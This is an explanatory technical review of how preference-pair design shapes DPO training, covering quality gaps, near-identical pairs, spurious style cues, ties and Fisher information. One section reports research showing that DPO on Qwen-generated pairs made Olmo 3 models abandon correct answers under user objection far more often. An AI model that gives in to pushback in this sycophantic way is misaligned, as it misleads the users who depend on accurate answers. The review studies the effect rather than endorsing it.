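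Model size was also a reasonable basis for labelling. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels in the best dataset, and using its labels instead gave a similar average score, 62.9.

### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space and classifies points by which side of the perpendicular hyperplane they fall on. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student trains to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's. On average, each step moves it along $v$, the better teacher's unit vector minus the worse teacher's.

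The part of $v$ that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \,\langle e_0, e_v \rangle$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that lie at right angles to the truth. The right-hand side is large only when the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own errors. In a space of many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so this seldom happens. With a student that is right 80% of the time, teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

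The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, the geometry implies that the student's accuracy in this example peaks at about 80.2%. With further training, the student approaches $v$ itself, which as a classifier is right only about 57% of the time, less often than either teacher. Here too, nothing in the pairs shows when to stop training. The assumption about errors is also strong, because language models learn from similar texts and may well share their mistakes.

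### The distribution that DPO converges to

Pan and colleagues approach the question from the other end and ask which model minimises DPO's loss on a given dataset. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ that of rejected ones. If the two members of each pair are independent draws from these distributions, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

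In words, DPO starts from the reference model and multiplies up whatever is more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. The reason is short. Take two responses $a$ and $b$. With independent draws, the chance that $a$ is the preferred one in a pair made up of the two is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the score. DPO therefore learns that score as its reward, whatever the annotators had in mind.

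Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses limit what training can achieve. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the trained model reproduces $\pi_w$. But developers usually set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less, which makes the exponent at least 10. At an exponent of 10, a response twice as common among the preferred as among the rejected has its probability multiplied by about 1,000 before rescaling. The trained model then does much more than imitate the preferred responses, so the formula supports Geng and colleagues more than Pan and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

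A companion theorem holds up less well. It states that a training step doesn't change the probability of a response that never occurs in the data. This would be roughly true if every response had its own parameter, but in a neural network all responses share parameters. The model that wrote 81 headings, for example, had learned to produce responses unlike any in its training pairs.

The assumption of independent draws also matters, because pairs made by revision violate it. Suppose an editor improves response A into B, B into C, and C into D, and the dataset contains the pairs B over A, C over B, and D over C in equal numbers. B and C are each preferred as often as they are rejected, so the formula multiplies both by 1 and gives C no advantage. Yet C is preferred in every comparison with B, and DPO on these pairs would raise C above B. The formula does not capture this because it uses only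 how often each response was preferred or rejected, not which responses were compared with each other.

When the rejected responses come from the model in training, the preferred ones stay fixed, and $\beta$ is small, DPO nearly reduces to fine-tuning on the preferred responses, because pushes against a model's own samples cancel out on average. In a test with UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a fixed opponent's, and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8. The same reasoning applies to the experiment in which Geng and colleagues used the student's own responses as the preferred ones. At the start of training, the pushes towards those responses roughly cancel, so the student learns mainly by moving away from its weaker sibling's responses.

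### Fixing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues also tested their conclusion directly, using the same model as Geng and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, a reward model ranked five responses from best to worst, and they held one side of the pair constant while varying the other. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 scores for UltraFeedback prompts. Before this training, the model scored 12.7.

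| Preferred response fixed at "best" | Score | Rejected response fixed at "worst" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 36.5 | Best over worst | 36.5 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | High over worst | 30.9 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | Medium over worst | 26.7 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | Low over worst | 25.8 |

Changing the preferred response moved the score by almost 11 points, compared with about 3 for changing the rejected one. But GSM8K scores were between 78.6 and 80.8 for all of these datasets, so the case rests largely on chat quality as rated by an AI judge.

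The right-hand side of the table doesn't separate the quality of the preferred response from the gap, because a better preferred response also widens the gap to the worst one. Further datasets varied the two separately. When the gap was nearly constant, better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the preferred responses were identical and only the rejected ones changed, a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is the best evidence for the view that the quality of the preferred response matters more than the gap, at least among pairs that already have some gap.

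### How far the two positions conflict

Geng and colleagues also varied both quantities. They built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. If the gaps in Pan and colleagues' pairs were already past that point, widening them would have added little, which is what they found. The two groups used different scorers, so one set of gaps can't be converted to the other's scale.

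The quality of the preferred responses also had a threshold. When they came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is more than 11 points weaker than the student, training still helped, but less than the size of the gap would predict. Once they reached about the student's own level, further improvements added little. Even the evidence from its advocates therefore shows that the gap is not sufficient by itself, because the preferred response must not be much worse than the model's own. High-quality preferred responses did not guarantee improvement either. In the only two datasets that made the model worse, the preferred responses came from the strongest model, which has 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones came from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. The probabilities of both responses fell during that training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

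Both studies thus find that a student learns little from a very small quality gap, that widening an already sufficient gap helps only slightly, and that poor preferred responses limit the gain. They disagree about preferred responses that are better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues find that these add little, while Pan and colleagues find that performance rises steadily as the preferred responses improve. The difference is probably due in part to how they measured performance. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, many with checkable answers, and took the best dataset for each preferred model, whereas Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2. A judge of chat answers may reward polish that would not affect the score on a mathematics test.

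The claim that a model cannot become much better than the preferred responses it is trained on is harder to defend, because even the "low over worst" pairs doubled the AlpacaEval score. But on a second set of prompts, the same kind of pair lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5, so training on pairs of poor responses carries a risk.

### Reasoning traces

Both studies dealt with general assistants. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model that writes out long chains of reasoning, using mathematics problems. Pairs in which a response from s1-7B was preferred over one from s1-3B, both weak models, worked about as well as pairs of verified correct and incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on the s1-7B responses alone made the model worse.

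They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and took the preferred ones from better and better models. Results in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, but results in other sciences and in coding rose steadily. The quality gap between preferred and rejected responses also widened. For step coherence, meaning how well each step follows from the last, it grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to this wider gap. But using a better model for the preferred responses raises both their quality and the gap, so the experiment fits the view of Pan and colleagues equally well.

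Another test varied only whether the final answers were correct. A different model wrote responses to the same 3,500 problems, and the team trained on all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as the preferred and rejected responses. The starting model scored about 71.1% in mathematics. Surprisingly, every combination improved on that, even pairs that preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one. Scores ranged from 71.9% for pairs with two incorrect answers to 73.0% for pairs that preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one.

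Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the answer. That is plausible when both answers are wrong, since one attempt can be closer to a solution. For the incorrect-over-correct pairs, it would require the reasoning behind the wrong answers to be at least as good as the reasoning behind the right ones. Alternatively, some of the gain may come from DPO on such material regardless of which response is labeled as preferred. But reversed labels did harm in the experiments of Geng and colleagues, so the two studies' results are somewhat at odds, though the differences in both are only a point or two.

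Finally, they scored the pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B for reasoning quality and kept those with the largest gaps. The top 5,000 did about as well as all 16,500, coming within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on hard mathematics. Step coherence was the most reliable criterion for choosing pairs. A random 5,000 might have come close too, so this result alone doesn't prove that the selection helped.

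### Use in released models

Much of the preference data for Olmo 3, a family of open models, was built this way, with Qwen3 32B writing the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on the preferred reasoning traces lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This confirms that training on pairs can improve a model when imitation no longer does. It leaves open whether weak responses are enough, because Qwen3 32B scores 83.2 on the same tests and is far stronger than the model being trained.

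For the version without long reasoning, the team had GPT-4.1 judge responses from a pool of up-to-date models. The average after DPO was 55.4, no better than with the previous generation's data. They suspected that the responses were all too good to differ much, and making the rejected responses worse did help. Adding weak models to the pool raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scored response raised it to 57.4. Pairs from the two Qwen models alone gave 57.6, and combining them with the GPT-judged pairs gave 60.4.

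The missing stopping point was also visible in practice. Scores on some tests peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, so the developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

Others have had mixed results. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model got worse when trained on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, until its developers switched off the mechanisms that balance work among the parts of its network. The training set-up seems to have been at fault, since a conventional model did not have this problem with the same recipe. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a decline that seems to come from the pairs themselves. Training a stronger student to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's responses to those of its 3-billion-parameter counterpart lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on a test of multi-step questions.

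### Other differences in the gap

According to the formula of Pan and colleagues, DPO amplifies any trait that is more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, not only quality. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced an example in Olmo 3. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training on the Qwen pairs alone resulted in a rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%.

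The pairs contained no examples of a model giving in like this. But Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO passed this difference on to the students through responses that looked harmless. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio of their rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, while KTO and both variants of APO produced at least as large an increase as DPO, so anchoring did not prevent the effect. This is some of the clearest evidence that a student can learn from the difference between two models alone, though in this case it learned a fault.

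Curci and colleagues argue that habits of style do similar damage. If the model that writes the preferred responses uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the other model uses it in a share $p_r$, then guessing the preferred response from that feature alone succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. In the Qwen3 data, the preferred response was the longer one in about 82% of pairs. In pairs from two OLMo 2 models, length didn't predict which response was preferred, but on mathematics problems formatting alone predicted it well.

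They compared data from single pairs of models with a dataset in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. The judged data raised a small OLMo 2 model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. With the single-pair data, the model got better at ranking the training pairs but not at the benchmarks, as one would expect if it was learning style. Qwen3 32B over 0.6B was among the pairs that failed, although it had worked for Olmo 3, so the outcome must also depend on the student, the prompts or the training settings.

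To address this, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, so that the preferred responses would not all share one model's traits. This raised the average score for three of the four student models. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain over the untrained model grew from 0.8 to 2.0 points, though the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

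## The argument for near-identical pairs

If DPO amplifies whatever is more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, developers can control what it amplifies by controlling how the two responses differ. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue on these grounds that the two responses in a pair should differ as little as possible. They make the case in a single paragraph, but it rests on four premises:

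1. A pair teaches only through the difference between its two responses.
2. Training can exploit any difference that predicts the label, whether or not it is relevant.
3. Near-identical pairs contain fewer irrelevant differences.
4. The difference that remains is the one that decided the label.

If all four hold, near-identical pairs show more clearly than distant ones what makes a response good.

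### Two pairs about one question

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. In pair A, the preferred response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra. Australia is a federation of six states, each with its own capital." The rejected response is identical except that it names Sydney.

In pair B, the preferred response is "It's Canberra." The rejected one opens with "What a great question!", gives three bullet points about Sydney, its harbour and its opera house, and ends by wishing the reader a wonderful trip.

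Both labels are correct, and for the same reason. But a learner that had only the texts and the labels could draw more lessons from pair B than from pair A:

| Possible lesson | Fits pair A | Fits pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Name the correct capital | yes | yes |
| Prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", whatever the question | yes | yes |
| Name the less famous city | yes | yes |
| Keep answers short | no | yes |
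| Avoid bullet points | no | yes |
| Avoid a warm tone | no | yes |
| Leave out facts that nobody asked for | no | yes |

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which features of a response account for its label. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that irrelevant differences make it harder. Pair A rules out the last four lessons but doesn't distinguish among the first three, so the learner also needs pairs about other questions. A pair about the capital of France would count against naming the less famous city, and a pair about Australia's largest city would count against always preferring Canberra. A near-identical pair therefore isolates a difference between two texts, but the learner needs several such pairs to identify the rule behind it.

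### What cancels within a pair

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study a simplified model in which the first premise holds exactly. They describe each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as its accuracy and its length, and the model has a weight for each feature. If $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the start of training, DPO's loss on a pair is

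$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \tilde\theta^{\top} \Delta\phi\big), \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

The product $\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi$ multiplies each feature's difference by the change in its weight and adds up the results. A feature that has the same value in both responses contributes nothing. In pair A, the sentence about the federation is the same in both responses, so only the city affects the total.

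In a real language model, the cancellation is less complete. The words before the city name have the same probability in both responses of pair A, so they cancel exactly. The words after it are also the same, but they follow "Canberra" in one response and "Sydney" in the other. DPO therefore pushes their probability up in one context and down in a very similar one, and the two pushes probably cancel only partly.

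Objectives that score each response separately, such as KTO and APO-zero, depart further from the premise. How strongly they push a response's probability up or down depends on how far that probability has already moved. When the two pushes in a pair differ in size, even the shared opening words get a net push up or down.

### Random and systematic differences

The simplified model also shows how irrelevant features gain weight. At the start of training, each feature's weight changes in proportion to the feature's average difference between preferred and rejected responses. If preferred responses are longer on average, the first step favors length. Moya and colleagues prove that irrelevant features generally still have some weight when training has converged. If differences in length tend to accompany differences in something relevant, such as accuracy, length can gain weight even when preferred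 responses are no longer than rejected ones on average.

Irrelevant differences between responses average out over many pairs only if they vary at random. Suppose both responses in each pair name Canberra, but one is longer. If the longer response wins half of the time, length gets a score of 0 in the Bradley–Terry model that best fits the data. If it wins 80% of the time, length gets a score of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. More pairs from the same source wouldn't change this.

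Random differences also average out only over many pairs. A feature unrelated to the label will be in the preferred response in about half of the pairs, but the share typically deviates by 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 pairs and by half a point in 10,000. Near-identical pairs avoid much of this noise, so they should help most when pairs are scarce.

Balance across the whole dataset may not be enough, either. Curci and colleagues point out that a formatting habit could be more common in preferred responses in mathematics but in rejected responses in coding. The two effects might cancel in the overall average, but a model can infer the subject from the prompt and exploit the habit in both.

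Moya and colleagues tested the premise by training a language model to choose between descriptions of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Others, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but were correlated with it in the training data. After DPO, the model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on data similar to the training data. Its accuracy fell to 74% on data without the correlation and to 64% on data where the correlation was reversed.

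Models don't always learn to rely on such cues. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, from Scale Labs, compared training data in which irrelevant cues were weakly or strongly correlated with the right answer. Models often, but not always, did worse when the correlation was stronger, and DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning.

Ordinary preference pairs contain many unwanted differences. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs of responses written by Llama 2. Only 42% of these differences concerned a relevant quality and favored the preferred response. After training on such pairs, the model's answers changed in much the same mix of ways that the preferred responses had differed from the rejected ones.

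### The editor's trace

Two responses that share most of their words have less room for irrelevant differences, so the third premise is true of the number of differences. But their consistency can matter more than their number. If an editor corrected wrong answers and always added "in fact" to the corrected sentence, the two responses in each pair would be more alike than almost any two written independently, yet "in fact" would predict the label every time. A set of less similar pairs whose style varied at random might mislead a model less.

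D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. A user had asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" was to a table of five restaurants. At one point the model's answer gave the number of Paris restaurants as two instead of three. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number in its revision, but it also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and removed a closing question to the user. It had been instructed to make the answer more engaging as well as clearer and more correct, which encouraged such changes. If most of its revisions contain similar flourishes, DPO will amplify them along with the accuracy.

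Such traces can be easy to detect. In the mathematics answers that Curci and colleagues studied, a simple classifier using only eleven formatting features ranked a preferred response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and every time for another. These models wrote their answers independently, but a model that edits an answer also tends to format text in particular ways.

One countermeasure, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), is to have a language model rewrite answers to make them either better or worse in a single respect. The edited text is then sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, so signs of editing no longer predict the label. This works only if the model leaves the same signs when it improves a text as when it worsens one.

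### Pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways

The first premise also means that when the responses in a near-identical pair are equally long, length cancels and the pair can't correct a preference for length that comes from elsewhere. In the example of the two Canberra answers, adding any number of copies of pair A to the data would leave the score for length at 1.39.

Adding *ties* does lower the score for length. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant ways and have a randomly assigned label. With as many ties as original pairs, the longer answer wins only 65% of the time overall, and the score falls to 0.62. Ties are close to the opposite of pair A, because the distance between their responses can be large while the quality gap is zero.

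Moya and colleagues added ties to the hotel data and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 87% with the reversed correlation and stayed at 92% on data like the original. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore selected ties on which the model had a strong preference. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 selected ties gave an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

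These experiments used artificial tasks in which the researchers knew which features were irrelevant. Constructing reliable ties for ordinary conversations remains an open problem. If a judge's idea of quality is flawed, ties based on that judgment also can't correct the flaw, a limit acknowledged in a reply under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method.

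Another approach uses pairs already in the data that differ only in style. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on questions about a set of texts, with a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The model's own answer was factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs, so DPO was penalizing correct answers for their wording, and accuracy did not improve.

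They then had a judge model find these pairs, reversed their labels and gave them a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. With $p = 1/3$ the weight is $1/2$, and the pushes on style cancel:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 0$$

Accuracy rose with this change. The cancellation assumes that every pair has the same difference in style, and it is exact only at the start of training. Still, the result suggests that developers can sometimes remove the effect of irrelevant differences without making the responses more similar.

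### Whether the remaining difference decided the label

The fourth premise clearly holds for pair A, because someone replaced a right answer with a wrong one and the label follows from the edit. Sampled pairs are less certain, since a judge has to find the difference and decide whether it matters. If two responses differ by 0.2 in Bradley–Terry score, the better one wins only 55% of the time, so a single label is weak evidence. The difficulty comes from the small gap in quality, not the small distance between the responses. Two responses can differ only in whether they say Canberra or Sydney, and anyone who knows the answer can still label the pair.

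Selecting sampled pairs for their similarity alone therefore gives poor results. Huang and Goyal tried this with Llama 2, using five of its own responses to each prompt. Training raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 12.6 to 14.8. When the selection also considered the quality gap, the score reached 22.4. They explain that choosing the most similar responses removes useful differences along with the noise.

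Even a label that is certain to be correct doesn't help if the model can't detect the difference between the paired examples. *Learning More from Less*, a 2026 paper on chart reading, describes training pairs built from a chart and an altered copy of it. GPT-5 mini rated how similar the two charts looked, and the researchers discarded the most similar pairs because overly difficult examples can do more harm than good. Nearly identical text answers could cause the same problem if a weak model doesn't understand the difference between them.

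People can also state which difference decided their preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example "I prefer this path because it avoids collisions". Its method trains the reward model to attribute the preference to the stated reason rather than to other features of the path. In principle, this could make even pair B informative if the annotator wrote "because the capital is Canberra". The method depends on people knowing and reporting their real reasons.

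Preferences about the response as a whole are a harder problem. If users want short, plain answers to factual questions, the brevity in pair B is a relevant difference, and a model won't learn it from any number of pairs like A. Someone who prefers a proof by induction to a proof by contradiction can't express this by changing one word, because the choice affects almost every line.

A partial answer is to hold the situation constant instead of the text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this for agents that operate web pages. For example, if two attempts reach the same page and one sets a priority field to "High" as instructed while the other sets it to "Low", the pair contains only those two actions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics by pairing a failed solution with a corrected one that ideally differs from it only at the critical error.

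The choice between two kinds of proof is also a single decision, so a pair could isolate it by including only the first few lines of each proof. But judging which choice was better may require the rest of the proof, and a pair that includes the rest will contain many other differences.

The conclusion also goes slightly beyond what the premises support. Pair A shows why one answer is better than the other, but not that the better one is good. If the user had asked for an answer in French, the same two responses would both be poor.

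### Near misses

The idea is much older than language models. In his 1970 thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, MIT computer scientist Patrick Winston introduced the *near miss*, a negative example that is very similar to a positive one. His standard example is a toy-block arch, in which two uprights support a third block. In one near miss, the same blocks are there but the uprights don't support the third one, so the learner concludes that support is essential. In another, the uprights touch, so the learner concludes that an arch needs a gap. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, Winston stresses that the student learns "something definite from a single example" instead of from 10,000 trials.

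According to *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015), Winston's program needed a teacher who knew how it represented the concept and who labeled the near misses. Developers of language models are in a weaker position than that teacher, because they can see that two texts differ by one word but not how many differences this makes inside the model.

Later results were mixed. In *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (2010), McLure, Friedman and Forbus found that near misses improved a program that learned concepts from drawings. In a later dissertation, McLure found that near misses helped in moderation, but that another way of learning the boundaries between concepts was more accurate and more stable.

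### The psychology of comparison

Psychologists found that people, too, notice differences more easily between similar things. In a 1994 experiment, Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman gave people a few minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs of words as they could. They wrote differences for more of the similar pairs, such as "hotel" and "motel", than of the dissimilar ones. This is because people compare two things by first matching up their parts. Once they have matched the wheels of a car with those of a motorcycle, they can easily see that the car has four and the motorcycle has two.

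This ease can also distort judgment. Markman and Douglas Medin found in 1995 that people justifying a choice between two products relied mostly on differences in features that both products had. An annotator might likewise notice that two answers give different dates and overlook a safety warning that only one contains.

### Counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets

Around 2020, language-processing researchers adopted the idea to stop classifiers from relying on accidental patterns. Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The result is called *counterfactually augmented data*. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Training on both made them less sensitive to irrelevant features such as the film's genre.

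Matt Gardner and colleagues used similar edits to test models. They asked the creators of ten datasets to make small changes to test examples, usually ones that changed the correct answer. Models did worse on these *contrast sets* than on the original tests, by up to 25%, so the original scores had overstated how well the models understood the tasks. *RePair* (2026) applies the same principle to search. It turns a wrongly retrieved result into a correct one for training by changing only the attribute that made it wrong.

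Contrast sets exposed models' weaknesses more reliably than training on edited data fixed them. In 2020 William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on counterfactually augmented data generalised no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust.

In 2022, Nitish Joshi and He He offered the explanation that editors tend to change only some of the features that matter, so a model trained on their edits may neglect the others. The same could happen with preference pairs. If every edit replaced one city with another, the model would learn about capitals but nothing about whether an answer was clear, complete or suited to the person who asked.

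## How much information a comparison carries

Statisticians who design experiments also must choose between changing one thing at a time and changing several at once. Their measure of how much information each observation contributes applies to comparisons between responses.

### Fisher information

Suppose that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as correctness and length, with unknown weights $w$, and that people choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Training a reward model on their comparisons is then, as Zhao notes, logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

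*Fisher information*, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how precisely data determine unknown quantities. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use it to decide which pairs people should label. One comparison contributes

$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}, \qquad p = \sigma\big(w^{\top}\Delta\phi\big)$$

where $\Delta\phi$ lists the differences between the two responses' features and $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. Contributions from separate comparisons add up. With enough data, a weight on which the comparisons hold 100 units of information has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$.

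The outer product $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$ is a table of the products of each pair of feature differences. If a feature has the same value in both responses, its row and column are all zeros and the comparison provides no information about its weight. If the responses are identical, the comparison provides no information about any weight. Doubling every difference quadruples this factor.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the result. It is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win, 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time and about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time. Shen, Sun and Ton liken a comparison with a near-certain result to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

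The two factors pull in opposite directions, because a larger difference also makes the result more predictable. With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the balance is as follows:

| Score difference | Better response wins | Information on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 |

A comparison carries the most information when the score difference $s$ satisfies $s \tanh(s/2) = 2$, or about 2.4. A developer who wants to know how much a feature matters should therefore compare responses with clearly different amounts of it. The texts can still be nearly identical, since changing one digit in a date can change the score a lot.

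These figures describe how well data refine an estimate that is already close to the truth. A learner that doesn't yet know whether correct answers are better than incorrect ones can learn this from a pair whose result is almost certain. Fisher information is low for such a pair because it uses the value of $p$ at the true weights.

### Correctness and length

With two features, it also matters how they vary together. Suppose correctness and length each have a true weight of 1, and two responses that differ in a feature always differ by one unit in that feature.

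If the more correct response is always the longer one, the better response wins 88% of the time in every pair. The data then determine that the weights on correctness and length sum to 2, but weights of 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1, no matter how many such pairs are collected.

Now let the more correct response be longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. In the first half $p(1-p)$ is 0.105. In the second half the features cancel, the odds are even and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. The average information matrix is

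$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.177 & -0.073 \\ -0.073 & 0.177 \end{pmatrix}$$

Because both weights are unknown, distinguishing them uses up some of the information about each, leaving $0.177 - 0.073^2/0.177 \approx 0.148$ per weight.

In a near-identical pair that differs only in correctness, the better response wins 73% of the time. The comparison gives 0.197 units of information about the weight on correctness and none about the weight on length. If half of the pairs differ only in correctness and half differ only in length, each weight gets half of that 0.197 per comparison on average.

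| Pairs | Information on correctness | Information on length |
|---|---|---|
| Both features always change together | 0 | 0 |
| Both change, length in a random direction | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Only correctness changes | 0.197 | 0 |
| Half change only correctness, half only length | 0.098 | 0.098 |

Near-identical pairs are far better than pairs in which length always accompanies correctness, but they are not necessarily better than varied pairs in which length is balanced. Learning the weights of correctness and length equally well takes about 50% more comparisons when a developer changes one feature at a time than when the pairs are varied and balanced. If the developer cares only about correctness, pairs that differ only in correctness work better.

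The result also depends on the size of the weights. If both are 3 instead of 1, changing one feature at a time gives 0.023 units of information about each weight, while changing both gives only 0.005. Half of the varied pairs have a nearly certain outcome, so they add little information. In the other half the features cancel, which shows that the weights are equal but not how large they are. The two designs are equally good when the weights are about 1.5, where the favored response in a pair that differs in one feature wins 82% of the time. Near-identical pairs are therefore more informative than varied pairs when each feature is important enough to decide most comparisons by itself.

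If length is irrelevant, with a true weight of 0, random differences in length barely reduce what comparisons reveal about correctness, as long as comparisons greatly outnumber features. Each comparison gives 0.197 units of information about correctness, as much as a near-identical pair, and another 0.197 about length, which helps to show that length doesn't matter. With $n$ comparisons and $k$ irrelevant features that vary at random, chance correlations remove roughly $k/n$ of the information about correctness. A language model represents thousands of features, so a few thousand varied pairs could lose much of that information.

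*Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (Nyarko, 2019) covers designs with many two-level attributes and assumes that every choice is close to even. To learn the separate effect of each attribute, the two options should differ in all the attributes shown. This follows from the formula, because near-even choices keep $p(1-p)$ at about 0.25, so every extra difference adds information.

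The advice changes when the value of one attribute depends on another. A joke might improve a casual answer and spoil a formal one. If one response is casual with a joke and the other is formal without one, joke and tone match in both, so the comparison gives no information on how much the match matters. If the responses differ only in whether they include a joke, joke and tone match in just one of them. For such two-way interactions, the best pairs differ in about half of the attributes, so some overlap between responses is useful even when irrelevant differences aren't a concern.

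### Comparison graphs

So far the features have been known. Without features, each response has its own unknown score, and what a dataset can determine about those scores depends on which responses it compares. Suppose an editor revises answer A into A′ and answer B into B′, and annotators prefer each revision to its original. From best to worst, the order could be A′, A, B′, B or B′, B, A′, A, because adding the same number to the scores of A and A′ doesn't change the predicted result of either comparison.

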